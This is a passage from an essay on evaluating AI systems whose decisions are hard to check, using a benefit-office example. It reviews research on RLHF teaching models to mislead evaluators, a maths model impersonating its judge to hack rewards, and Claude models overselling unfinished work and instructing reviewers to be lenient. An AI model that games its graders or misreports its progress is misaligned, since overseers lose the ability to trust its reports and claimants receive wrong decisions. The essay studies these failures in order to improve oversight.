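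The claimant could still object that the system would have refused her whatever her evidence was. There is a good answer to this if the doctor was free to reach a different decision, because he gave her evidence a fair hearing. If he merely read the draft and found it convincing, her complaint is much stronger. A system that starts from a refusal may select evidence to support it, including the surgeon's encouraging note and omitting the worrying blood test. So even in a single case, a sign that the reasons are unfaithful should make a reviewer look harder for missing evidence.

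The principle is much less helpful for deciding whether to rely on the system. Suppose the office issues 1,000 decisions and has a doctor thoroughly check 50 of them. Good reasons can justify those 50, however the system reached them, but nobody has established that the reasons for the other 950 are good. What the system responds to matters a great deal for those decisions, because the office is trusting it to respond properly to evidence that no person has examined.

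The office could avoid this problem by having a doctor check all 1,000, but then the system would save little work. It could also rely on the system's past accuracy without knowing its reasons, as people rely on drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. That is reasonable while new cases resemble the old ones. The mine accident shows how this can fail, because a system that refuses everyone from the region looks accurate until the region's claimants change.

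Knowing the actual reasons also lets an office fix the system. If it discovers that the office code influences decisions, it can remove the code from the files, along with the letterheads and addresses that reveal it, and test whether the decisions improve. It would have no reason to try this if it knew only that the arguments looked good.

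## When convincing reasons support wrong conclusions

Suppose the benefit office has its system write four drafts of the decision about the warehouse worker and sends her the one its graders rate highest. Her file contains the blood test that suggests an infection. The graders correctly mark each draft out of ten for soundness and out of ten for style, then add the two marks to get its rating.

| How the draft treats the blood test | Soundness | Style | Rating |
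|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why it matters and asks for another test | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Mentions it as a reason for doubt | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Mentions it in passing | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Leaves it out | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The office sends the last draft, which is the least sound of the four. Choosing a draft at random would have given an average soundness of 6.75.

If soundness and style are unrelated, the best-rated draft will tend to be better than average on both. For example, if both follow a bell curve and style marks have twice the standard deviation of soundness marks, the best-rated of 16 drafts will be about 0.8 standard deviations sounder than a typical draft, compared with about 1.8 if the graders had marked soundness alone. Choosing by rating does harm when features that make a draft worse also raise its rating. Failing to mention a weakness in the argument, for instance, makes a draft shorter,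 more confident and easier to follow.

Training on graders' approval reinforces whatever earns it, so it can encourage misleading omissions without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose leaving out the blood test gains a draft one point for confidence, and a grader who notices the omission takes off three. If graders notice one time in five, the omission gains one point and loses 0.6 on average, so training will encourage it. Once graders notice more than a third of the time, training discourages it, so the rubric's list of issues matters in training too.

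Training that removes only the errors graders can see can make a system more accurate and still make review useless. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 draft decisions are wrong, and graders can see the error in 100 of them. They reject those 100 and approve the other 900, including 100 wrong ones. After training removes the visible errors, only 100 drafts are wrong, but graders approve all 1,000, so 100 wrong decisions still reach claimants.

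### Evidence from training on approval

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the chat model to earn high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. One small model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

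Human evaluators approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the models were barely more accurate. On story questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, acceptance of the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. But the trained model invented more believable evidence, and its arguments no longer revealed errors by switching from one answer to the other partway through. Its faulty programs could pass all the tests that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's typically failed the first.

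The story experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. They repeated one version of the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher rewards no longer came with lower accuracy. When they used Llama 3.1 without the story text, it learned little, but accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text.

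Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgments or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the effect, with good reason. The figures from Wen and colleagues are poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they are still a reason for concern in an office whose graders would read the letters without the files.

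Other experiments support the mechanism. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of responses earning the top rating rose 48% after RLHF, to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

The clearest recent case comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with a weaker model as judge. They had the right answers but did not use them in training. The judge's scores kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words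 to 500. Unlike the reward model in the story experiment, this judge could read the whole problem and solution. But it was a language model, so the result does not show that the same tricks would have fooled people.

### Apparent success on hard-to-check work

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that in his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often oversold what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they had not, mostly on large tasks that a program could not easily check. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that training rewarded it, but doubts that the models were deliberately sabotaging anything. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

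Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped, but write-ups sometimes convinced it that an unfinished task was complete. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Models that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews.

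These are one researcher's observations from April 2026, and he notes that he uses the models in unusual ways, often leaving them to work alone for long periods near the limit of their abilities. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks equally demanding relative to the models' abilities. He also thought it very likely to persist where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Decisions about how much pain a claimant should work through fit that description.

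### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this reasoning to a plan with much higher stakes, in which AI systems would do more and more of the research on whether the next, more capable system is safe. Each round would end with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong even if none of the systems doing the research were trying to sabotage it.

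Bowkis and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see how it behaves. Researchers must instead use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments, so systems trained on people's approval will make them too, and the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may also be unlike any a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research contains hidden errors as well, but in most fields later experiments expose them, whereas in AI safety research the first sign of an error could be a dangerous system already in use.

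Even if the individual studies are correct, the assessment could be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rest on the same assumption about how AI systems work. As an illustration, suppose the next system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each paper would reach a reassuring result 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% if it were unsafe. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance that the system is unsafe to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case each paper would be reassuring 90% of the time whether or not the system was safe. Then, after the same ten results, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 1 in 11.

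The best answer to this argument is that errors people have missed so far may still be possible to find. Reviewers can use AI systems too, and developers can reward a critic for finding the faults that the author was rewarded for hiding. Developers can also measure how many errors get through by giving the model research problems that people solved after its training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose such experiments. This answer is more persuasive for faults within one paper than for an error in an assumption that ten papers share, because a critic could examine each paper separately and find nothing wrong. Even for single papers, it depends on whether critics can help a judge who knows less than the author.

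### Putting a critic in front of the judge

In *adversarial review*, a second system attacks a justification before a judge decides whether to accept it. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for opposite answers. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Both methods rely on the hope that refuting a false claim is easier than making it convincing.

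The refusal in the warehouse worker's case leaves out her blood test. The critic objects that a laboratory report from early May shows high inflammation. This could mean a spinal infection, which might keep her off work well past next February. The drafting system replies that surgery can cause inflammation and that the surgeon noted good progress. The critic then cites an April report with a normal reading and adds that the surgeon wrote the note before the May test.

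The critic's objection gives a clerk acting as judge something he can check himself, the dates in the two reports. He needs little medical knowledge to see that an operation in March poorly explains a reading that was normal in April and high in May. He still can't tell whether the patient has an infection, so he should ask a doctor to investigate before the office decides.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with judges who had to answer questions about stories they could not read. Two copies of a model that had the story argued for different answers, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. A single advocate, assigned the wrong answer half the time, helped less.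 With one, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%.

Researchers also made AI advocates' arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when this was done for two advocates arguing opposing sides, but less accurate when it was done for a single advocate with no opponent.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that, across nine tasks, AI judges did better with debate than with a single advocate who might have to defend the wrong answer. But where the judges could see everything the debaters saw, as in maths and logic, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judges answer alone. Some of its benefit in the story experiments therefore came from supplying missing information. Single advocates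 could still mislead judges even when they could choose which answer to defend, because judges were equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments tested judges who already held mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single advocate reduced it by 1.3%.

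*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The table gives the results alongside those of Khan and colleagues. The AI judges from the later experiment had no instructions about what to believe.

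| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
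| Carro and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In the later experiment, the debate group's accuracy improved by 16 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A single advocate did not help a separate group, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group had only about 90 people, so its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debates corrected some false beliefs but did not make the judges reliable.

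Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma 3 4B's decline were statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. When they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. On average, reading both sides slightly strengthened the view it started with.

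Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest why results vary so much. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with each answer. In three of five pairings, the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed. In the other two, where the critic had no clear effect, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before paying for a critic, an office could cheaply test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its objections.

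A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so adversarial review takes much less work than a full debate.

A critic can also help during training. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained their maths model against a critic, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they trained on the right answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, and the model stopped impersonating the judge. An office without right answers could not tell when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

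This result supports the reply to Bowkis and colleagues, because the judge was weaker than the model it supervised and had no access to the correct answers. But each maths problem had one correct final answer, and nobody had to decide how much a set of imperfect studies proves, which is the judgment that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

### When debate fails

A critic cannot help if the decisive fact is missing from the file. If nobody has given the warehouse worker a blood test, neither system can cite one, and the refusal may stand however many objections the critic raises. A critic is hardly more help when the judge cannot check the facts. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened their judge by disabling its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to invent quotations and falsely claim that the other side had misread the question, and the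 judge was easily swayed. Letting the author reply made up for part of this weakness, so a rebuttal may be worth including when the judge is weak, even though it added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

Debate also fails when both sides share an error. If both systems learned from old decisions that treated the hospital's figure as valid for every occupation, neither will object that the warehouse worker's job involves lifting. Suppose 40 of every 100 wrong drafts depend on such a shared error. A critic that caught all of the other 60 would still miss those 40, and the clerk might trust them more because they had survived criticism.

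A judge who rewards fluency gives the critic the same incentive to mislead that the author had. In early runs of the maths experiment, which had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the models in some way.

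### Practical safeguards

The office should keep at least one grader out of training. Suppose that after a round of training, the approval rate from the grader used in training rises from 80% to 95%, but the rate from a grader in a different model family rises only from 80% to 84%. Most of the apparent improvement is probably specific to the first grader. The four-point gain they share may not reflect better outputs either, since both graders may approve confident prose more often. Doctors could check this by examining a random sample of complete files, provided the office keeps their verdicts out of training too.

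A critic used in training has to keep up with the system. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic worked no better than no critic. The office could therefore train the critic alongside the drafting system, but it should use other graders to decide whether that system is good enough to deploy.

The office, not the drafting system, should write the reviewers' instructions. Greenblatt's experience suggests that the instructions should name the kinds of cheating to look for, such as omitted test results and figures applied to the wrong patients. Reviewers should also see the file before the draft, so they can form a view before reading an argument for one side. Every objection should cite a page the judge can open, and a program can check that the quotations are genuine.

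If the office uses several judges, they should vote without discussing the case. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, majority votes by groups of human judges were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, letting people talk afterwards did not improve accuracy. Discussion could be harmful among AI judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

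Judges should also say how confident they are. After a debate, people who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone, but they made only 27.6% of the judgments. The office could send low-confidence cases to a doctor, but it should still include high-confidence cases in the random checks.

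## Choosing an evaluation regime and testing it on known cases

Rubrics, consistency checks, planted cues and critics can each give the benefit office a reason to accept or reject a draft. The office's *evaluation regime* is the combination of tests it uses and the weight it gives each one. The regime may be bad at separating right decisions from wrong ones, so the office should try it on *reference cases*, whose right answers or later outcomes the evaluator knows but hides from the system and the graders. If drafts that pass are right no more often than drafts that fail, passing is not a reason to accept a draft, even if each test looks sensible.

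### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Reviewers have to judge a research proposal by its reasons because nobody has run the experiments yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such judgments by paying researchers to run the experiments for 43 ideas, 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and experts had scored them in an earlier study. Each of 43 researchers received a random idea from the topics they preferred, without learning whether a person or an AI system had proposed it. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work, including writing a short paper. The papers were then scored by 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from.

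The table gives the average scores out of ten.

| | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but none of those differences was significant when each idea counted once. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. That comparison is weaker because the four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent. The study therefore gives much better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that those ideas were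 worse, which it doesn't establish. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points, while those of the human ideas fell by 0.05 (p = 0.003 for the difference).

A funder who relied on the first set of scores would have favoured the AI ideas for an advantage that disappeared once someone tried them. The scores also seem to have been little help in choosing among the AI ideas. The correlation between expected and eventual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. With only 24 AI ideas, the 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.25 to 0.54.

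### Why the reviewers changed their minds

Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that their success was hard to predict. After the experiments, almost all the reviewers considered the results, and a method that barely improved on a simpler one got a low score. They also noticed faults that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with established methods and heavy computing requirements.

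Reviewers could have caught some of these faults from the start. One AI idea, for example, called for data that a search would have shown did not exist. But only an experiment can show whether a new prompting method beats an old one. By comparing scores from before and after testing the ideas, an evaluator can see which faults a better rubric would catch and which need an experiment.

Changes to the projects explain only a little of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. Reviewers had praised one AI idea for its plan to have native speakers rate the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a model grader instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. In all, researchers dropped planned human ratings from six AI ideas and no human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

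The later scores are also opinions, but the reviewers who gave them had seen real results. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so we can learn little from the study about the ideas of current systems. The finding about reviewers should hold for longer, since they will have to guess whether an untested method works whoever proposes it.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Model graders have similar trouble. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, collected early versions of 26 research ideas and gave a model judge two later versions of each. One was the version the original researchers went on to carry out, with the results removed. The other was an untested rewrite that a language model had produced in one attempt. The judge preferred the researchers' version on novelty by 19 pairs to 3, but on overall quality by only 13 to 10. In the remaining pairs, its preference depended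 on the order of the two versions.

Letting a judge search the literature did not help. Its preference for the authors' version on novelty shrank to 13 pairs, against 9 for the rewrite, although it changed its preference on few pairs and the shift could be due to chance. The authors' claims were specific, so the search found similar recent work, while some of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything, so the judge did not challenge them. Li and Chen recommend marking a claim as unsupported when the search finds no match for it. The benefit office could apply the same rule to a draft that cites "clinical experience" without naming a study or a hospital.

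These ten pairs may not all be mistakes. Authors sometimes choose badly, and nobody carried out the rewrites to see whether any were better. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by having people carry out every idea in the comparison, including those with low scores.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) also suggests that one grade cannot substitute for another. It scored 953 economics papers, 912 of them written by AI, and found a correlation of only 0.098 between idea quality and execution quality. Language models produced both scores, so the correlation describes the grades rather than how useful the papers turned out to be.

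Grades can also improve without anyone knowing whether the work has. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Zhang (2026) had a small model refine research ideas, and their average rubric score rose from 3.9 to 6.4. The same model wrote and graded the ideas. A blinded check by other models supported the improvement, but nobody carried the ideas out, and Zhang cautions that the scores can't replace doing so. A laboratory could still use the scores to decide what to try first, provided that it also tried a few low-scoring ideas to check whether the high-scoring ones work better.

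### Testing the benefit office's graders

The office can run a similar test on old cases. Suppose it picks 200 cases in which the system found that the claimant's condition would last 12 months, and it has followed up all of the claimants. The graders see each file as it stood on the day of the decision and pass or fail the system's reasons.

| | Finding proved right | Finding proved wrong | Total | Share right |
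|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders passed it | 136 | 24 | 160 | 85% |
| Graders failed it | 22 | 18 | 40 | 55% |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 | 79% |

The grades are correlated with the outcomes. Overall, 79% of the findings were right, compared with 85% of those that passed and 55% of those that failed. The gap between passes and fails is too large to be due to chance. But the graders caught only 18 of the 42 errors (43%), and most of the findings they failed were right.

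If the office reversed every finding that failed, it would correct 18 errors but make 22 correct findings wrong, so it would end up with fewer right decisions than if it had no graders. The office would do better to treat a fail as a reason for a second look. A doctor who reviewed the 40 failed findings would see 18 errors, whereas 40 findings chosen at random would contain about eight.

Whether the office should accept a pass without review depends on the cost of a review relative to the cost of a wrong finding. Suppose a doctor's review costs $300 and corrects any error, and a wrong finding costs the office $1,500. A review is then worth paying for when the chance of error is above 20%. The office should review the findings the graders failed, 45% of which are wrong, and accept those they passed, 15% of which are wrong. If a wrong finding costs $3,000, the threshold falls to 10%, and the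 doctor should review everything, even though the graders are just as accurate as before.

Some of the 24 errors the graders missed may have been reasonable forecasts that turned out wrong. The office can learn how many errors a careful reader could have caught by asking doctors to grade the same files without knowing the outcomes. If the doctors also catch about 18 errors, replacing the graders will not help much, and the office needs better evidence in its files.

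The office should also break the results down by type of case. The 160 passes might include 100 findings about physical illness, of which 91 were right, and 60 about mental illness, of which 45 were right. The average of 85% would then be too low for physical illness, where 91% of the approved findings were right, and too high for mental illness, where 75% were right.

Evaluators can also use reference cases to decide whether to add another test. Suppose a test changes the regional office code in each case and flags the case if the system's finding changes. It flags 7 of the 136 approved cases that were right and 6 of the 24 that were wrong. If the office sends those 13 to a doctor, 129 of the remaining 147 are right, or 88%, compared with 85% of all 160 approved cases. The test would add nothing if it flagged only findings that the graders had already failed, even if it did well by itself.

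Two hundred cases are enough to show that the grades are informative, but not to measure the catch rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 42 runs from about 29% to 58%. The office would need about 95 errors, or about 450 cases at this error rate, to narrow the interval to ten points either way.

All 200 findings also favoured the claimant, so the office can't learn anything from the results about refusals like the warehouse worker's. Graders who are good at spotting an exaggerated illness may often overlook a missing blood test. The office would need a separate set of reference cases, drawn from the refused claimants it has traced.

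### Findings that never resolve

Suppose the system finds that a claimant's heart failure will last a year, and she dies in a car accident three months later. Nobody will learn whether the finding was right, but the accident has nothing to do with the quality of the system's reasons. So the office can reasonably assume that its graders are as good on her file as on those of other heart patients.

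The assumption is much weaker for a finding that pain prevents a claimant from working. Such findings stay unresolved because of their subject matter, which may also make graders judge them less well. Graders' results on heart failure and broken bones cannot show whether it does.

Even if the graders are equally good at judging both kinds of finding, a pain finding that passes may be less likely to be right. On the reference cases, the graders passed 86% of right findings and 57% of wrong ones. If those rates hold for the pain findings but only 60% of those findings are right, one that passes has a 69% chance of being right, instead of 85%. The office cannot find out whether the true share of right findings is 60%, so it should report the results for a range of plausible shares.

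An evaluator can partly test whether the graders' skill carries over from one kind of case to another. It can set aside the depression cases, estimate the catch rate from the others, and compare that estimate with the true rate for depression. If the two are close, it has some reason to extend the estimate to another kind of case. If the catch rate is 60% for fractures and 15% for depression, it has little reason to expect any particular rate for pain. Someone making forecasts for 2060 can likewise check whether the graders do as well on five-year forecasts as on one-year forecasts, although 35-year forecasts may fail for reasons that do not arise within five years.

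When reasonable people disagree about the answer, such as how much pain a claimant should work through, we can't use outcomes to establish the right answer for a reference case. The authority responsible for the benefit rule can instead decide some model cases, and the office can then test whether graders follow those decisions. Good results would show that the graders apply the authority's policy, but not that the policy is right.

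### Testing non-expert graders

To test whether assistance works for graders who know less than the system, researchers use tasks that are too hard for the graders but that experts can mark. This is called *sandwiching* because the system's ability lies between the graders' and the experts'.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes the method as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get good answers from a model, using whatever assistance the researchers are testing. Experts take no part in this loop, since the aim is to learn what would happen without them. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the assistance and have the non-experts try again. In a first trial, non-experts answered two sets of hard questions by getting information from a language model in conversation. Bowman and colleagues call the results imperfect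 but surprisingly good.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who ask an AI system for software in everyday language but cannot fully describe what they want or reliably check the result. It measures an oversight method by the gap between what these users achieve and what an expert supervisor would achieve.

The benefit office could use the 42 known errors in the same way. Suppose clerks catch 18 alone and 27 with an AI critic's help, while doctors catch 33. The critic has closed 60% of the gap between clerks and doctors (9 of 15 errors). The office should also count false alarms, because a critic that led clerks to fail every finding would help them catch all 42. If clerks wrongly fail 22 findings alone and 60 with the critic's help, much of the improvement comes from failing more findings indiscriminately.

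A critic that passes this test has helped people judge cases that doctors can judge, but a sandwiching experiment cannot confirm that it will also help with cases too hard for the doctors. The experiment also counts any mistakes the doctors make as correct answers, so where the office knows what happened to a claimant, it should mark the clerks against that outcome too.

### Outcomes, justifiability or explanation quality

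People disagree about how much an evaluation regime should depend on reasons. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), the philosopher Stefan Buijsman reviews the case for judging systems by their results. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors may trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable AI system even if nobody can explain it. Another philosopher, Alex John London, points out that doctors often use treatments whose workings they do not understand, and that preferring an explainable diagnosis to a more accurate one would harm patients.

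*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) also argues that regulators should emphasize validation more, meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. It considers a system unsuitable for high-stakes use if it can explain its outputs but lacks this evidence, because a good explanation can lead people to trust the outputs more than they should.

When outcomes arrive soon and in large numbers, it is hard to dispute that a system should be judged by its record. A benefit system that drafts eloquent decisions but predicts recovery poorly should not decide appeals. But reliability can't guide decisions when nobody can measure it. A system that gives advice about the climate in 2060 can't be validated by its record for decades, and governments will have to choose policies in the meantime, with or without its advice.

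On the opposing view, a decision that affects someone must be justifiable to her. A claimant who does not know why she lost cannot correct a mistake in her file or argue that the rule favours her. If her finding is one of the 15% that the graders wrongly approved, the other 85% do not help her. This objection would stand even if the system's record were much better, so testing by outcomes cannot answer it.

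Buijsman adds that people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations too, because an accurate system can lead to bad decisions when people use it badly. In one experiment he describes, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with advice from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. The advice didn't help, mainly because people usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, with 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse and put in less effort than those with a 75% accurate one.

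The office should therefore test its officials and its system together. But these experiments do not show that explanations would have solved the problem. The people judging hotel reviews trusted the system too little, while the recruiters apparently relied on it too much, and a persuasive explanation could make the recruiters' mistake worse. Buijsman concedes that current explanations of AI outputs typically fall short. He proposes that a person should be able to explain the final decision without referring to how the system works. This fits Muralidharan and Savulescu's view that good reasons can justify a decision whatever produced it.

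Groth and colleagues' proposal to measure performance by explanation quality can be applied even to advice about 2060, but it depends on a link between good explanations and right answers. That link was real but weak among the 200 findings, and the group of research ideas that scored better beforehand did no better in the experiments. Evaluators should report explanation grades only as grades of explanations unless they have measured the link, in which case they can use the grades as a proxy for performance.

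None of these views gives the office a complete regime. The office should use outcomes to decide which kinds of case the system may handle and, in every case, require reasons that the claimant can challenge. Explanation grades can then help the office choose which drafts a doctor should read, with more weight given to the grades the better they have predicted errors on reference cases.

### Holding people accountable for results or for method

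Managers face a similar choice when they supervise people. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015) reviews psychological experiments on whether to emphasise process or outcomes. An official accountable for process has to defend how she reached a decision, while one accountable for outcomes has to answer for how it turned out. According to the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a full description of her accountability also has to specify whom she answers to, under what rules and with what consequences.

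Earlier research had suggested that holding people accountable for outcomes tends to make their judgment worse. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested this over a longer period. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for outcomes, for process or for both. Those accountable for outcomes forecast more accurately than those accountable only for process. The group accountable for both did not clearly differ from the outcome group.

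This is good evidence from a large experiment, but the setting favoured judging by outcomes. The questions resolved during the tournament, so forecasters could learn which of their methods worked. A clerk who refuses appeals and never hears from the claimants again cannot learn this way. A bonus based on outcomes would depend only on the awards the office reviews, so she could protect it by refusing every difficult claim. Chang and colleagues studied people, so their result is only suggestive for AI systems, which developers can train on outcomes or on graders' approval of their reasoning.

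The office could hold its forecasters and developers accountable for accuracy where it follows up a representative sample of cases, and for their methods elsewhere.

### Legal duties to give reasons

An office may have to give reasons even if it doubts their value as evidence. As the disability cases showed, American courts send decisions back when the reasons do not connect the evidence to the conclusion. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on AI.

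The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the body using the system (the *deployer*) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers only fully automated decisions.

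Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed other parts of the Act, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the general starting date did not change. The amended *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. It postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, including the one that classifies these systems as high-risk. A deployer might therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk under Article 86 until then. An office that relied on this argument would take a legal risk only to delay a letter it will soon have to write.

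The duty matters for evaluation because a plausible letter may not fulfil it. If the regional office code determined a refusal but the letter gives only a medical argument, the letter misdescribes both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. To discover this, an office would need faithfulness tests rather than grades for the letter. A letter that accurately described a wrong decision could still satisfy Article 86, so compliance is not evidence that the decision was correct.

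### Choosing the tests

Which test should have the most weight depends on why the answer is hard to check. The table gives a starting point for each obstacle: delay, cost, unrealised choices, limited knowledge and disagreement.

| Obstacle | Primary test | Supporting test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
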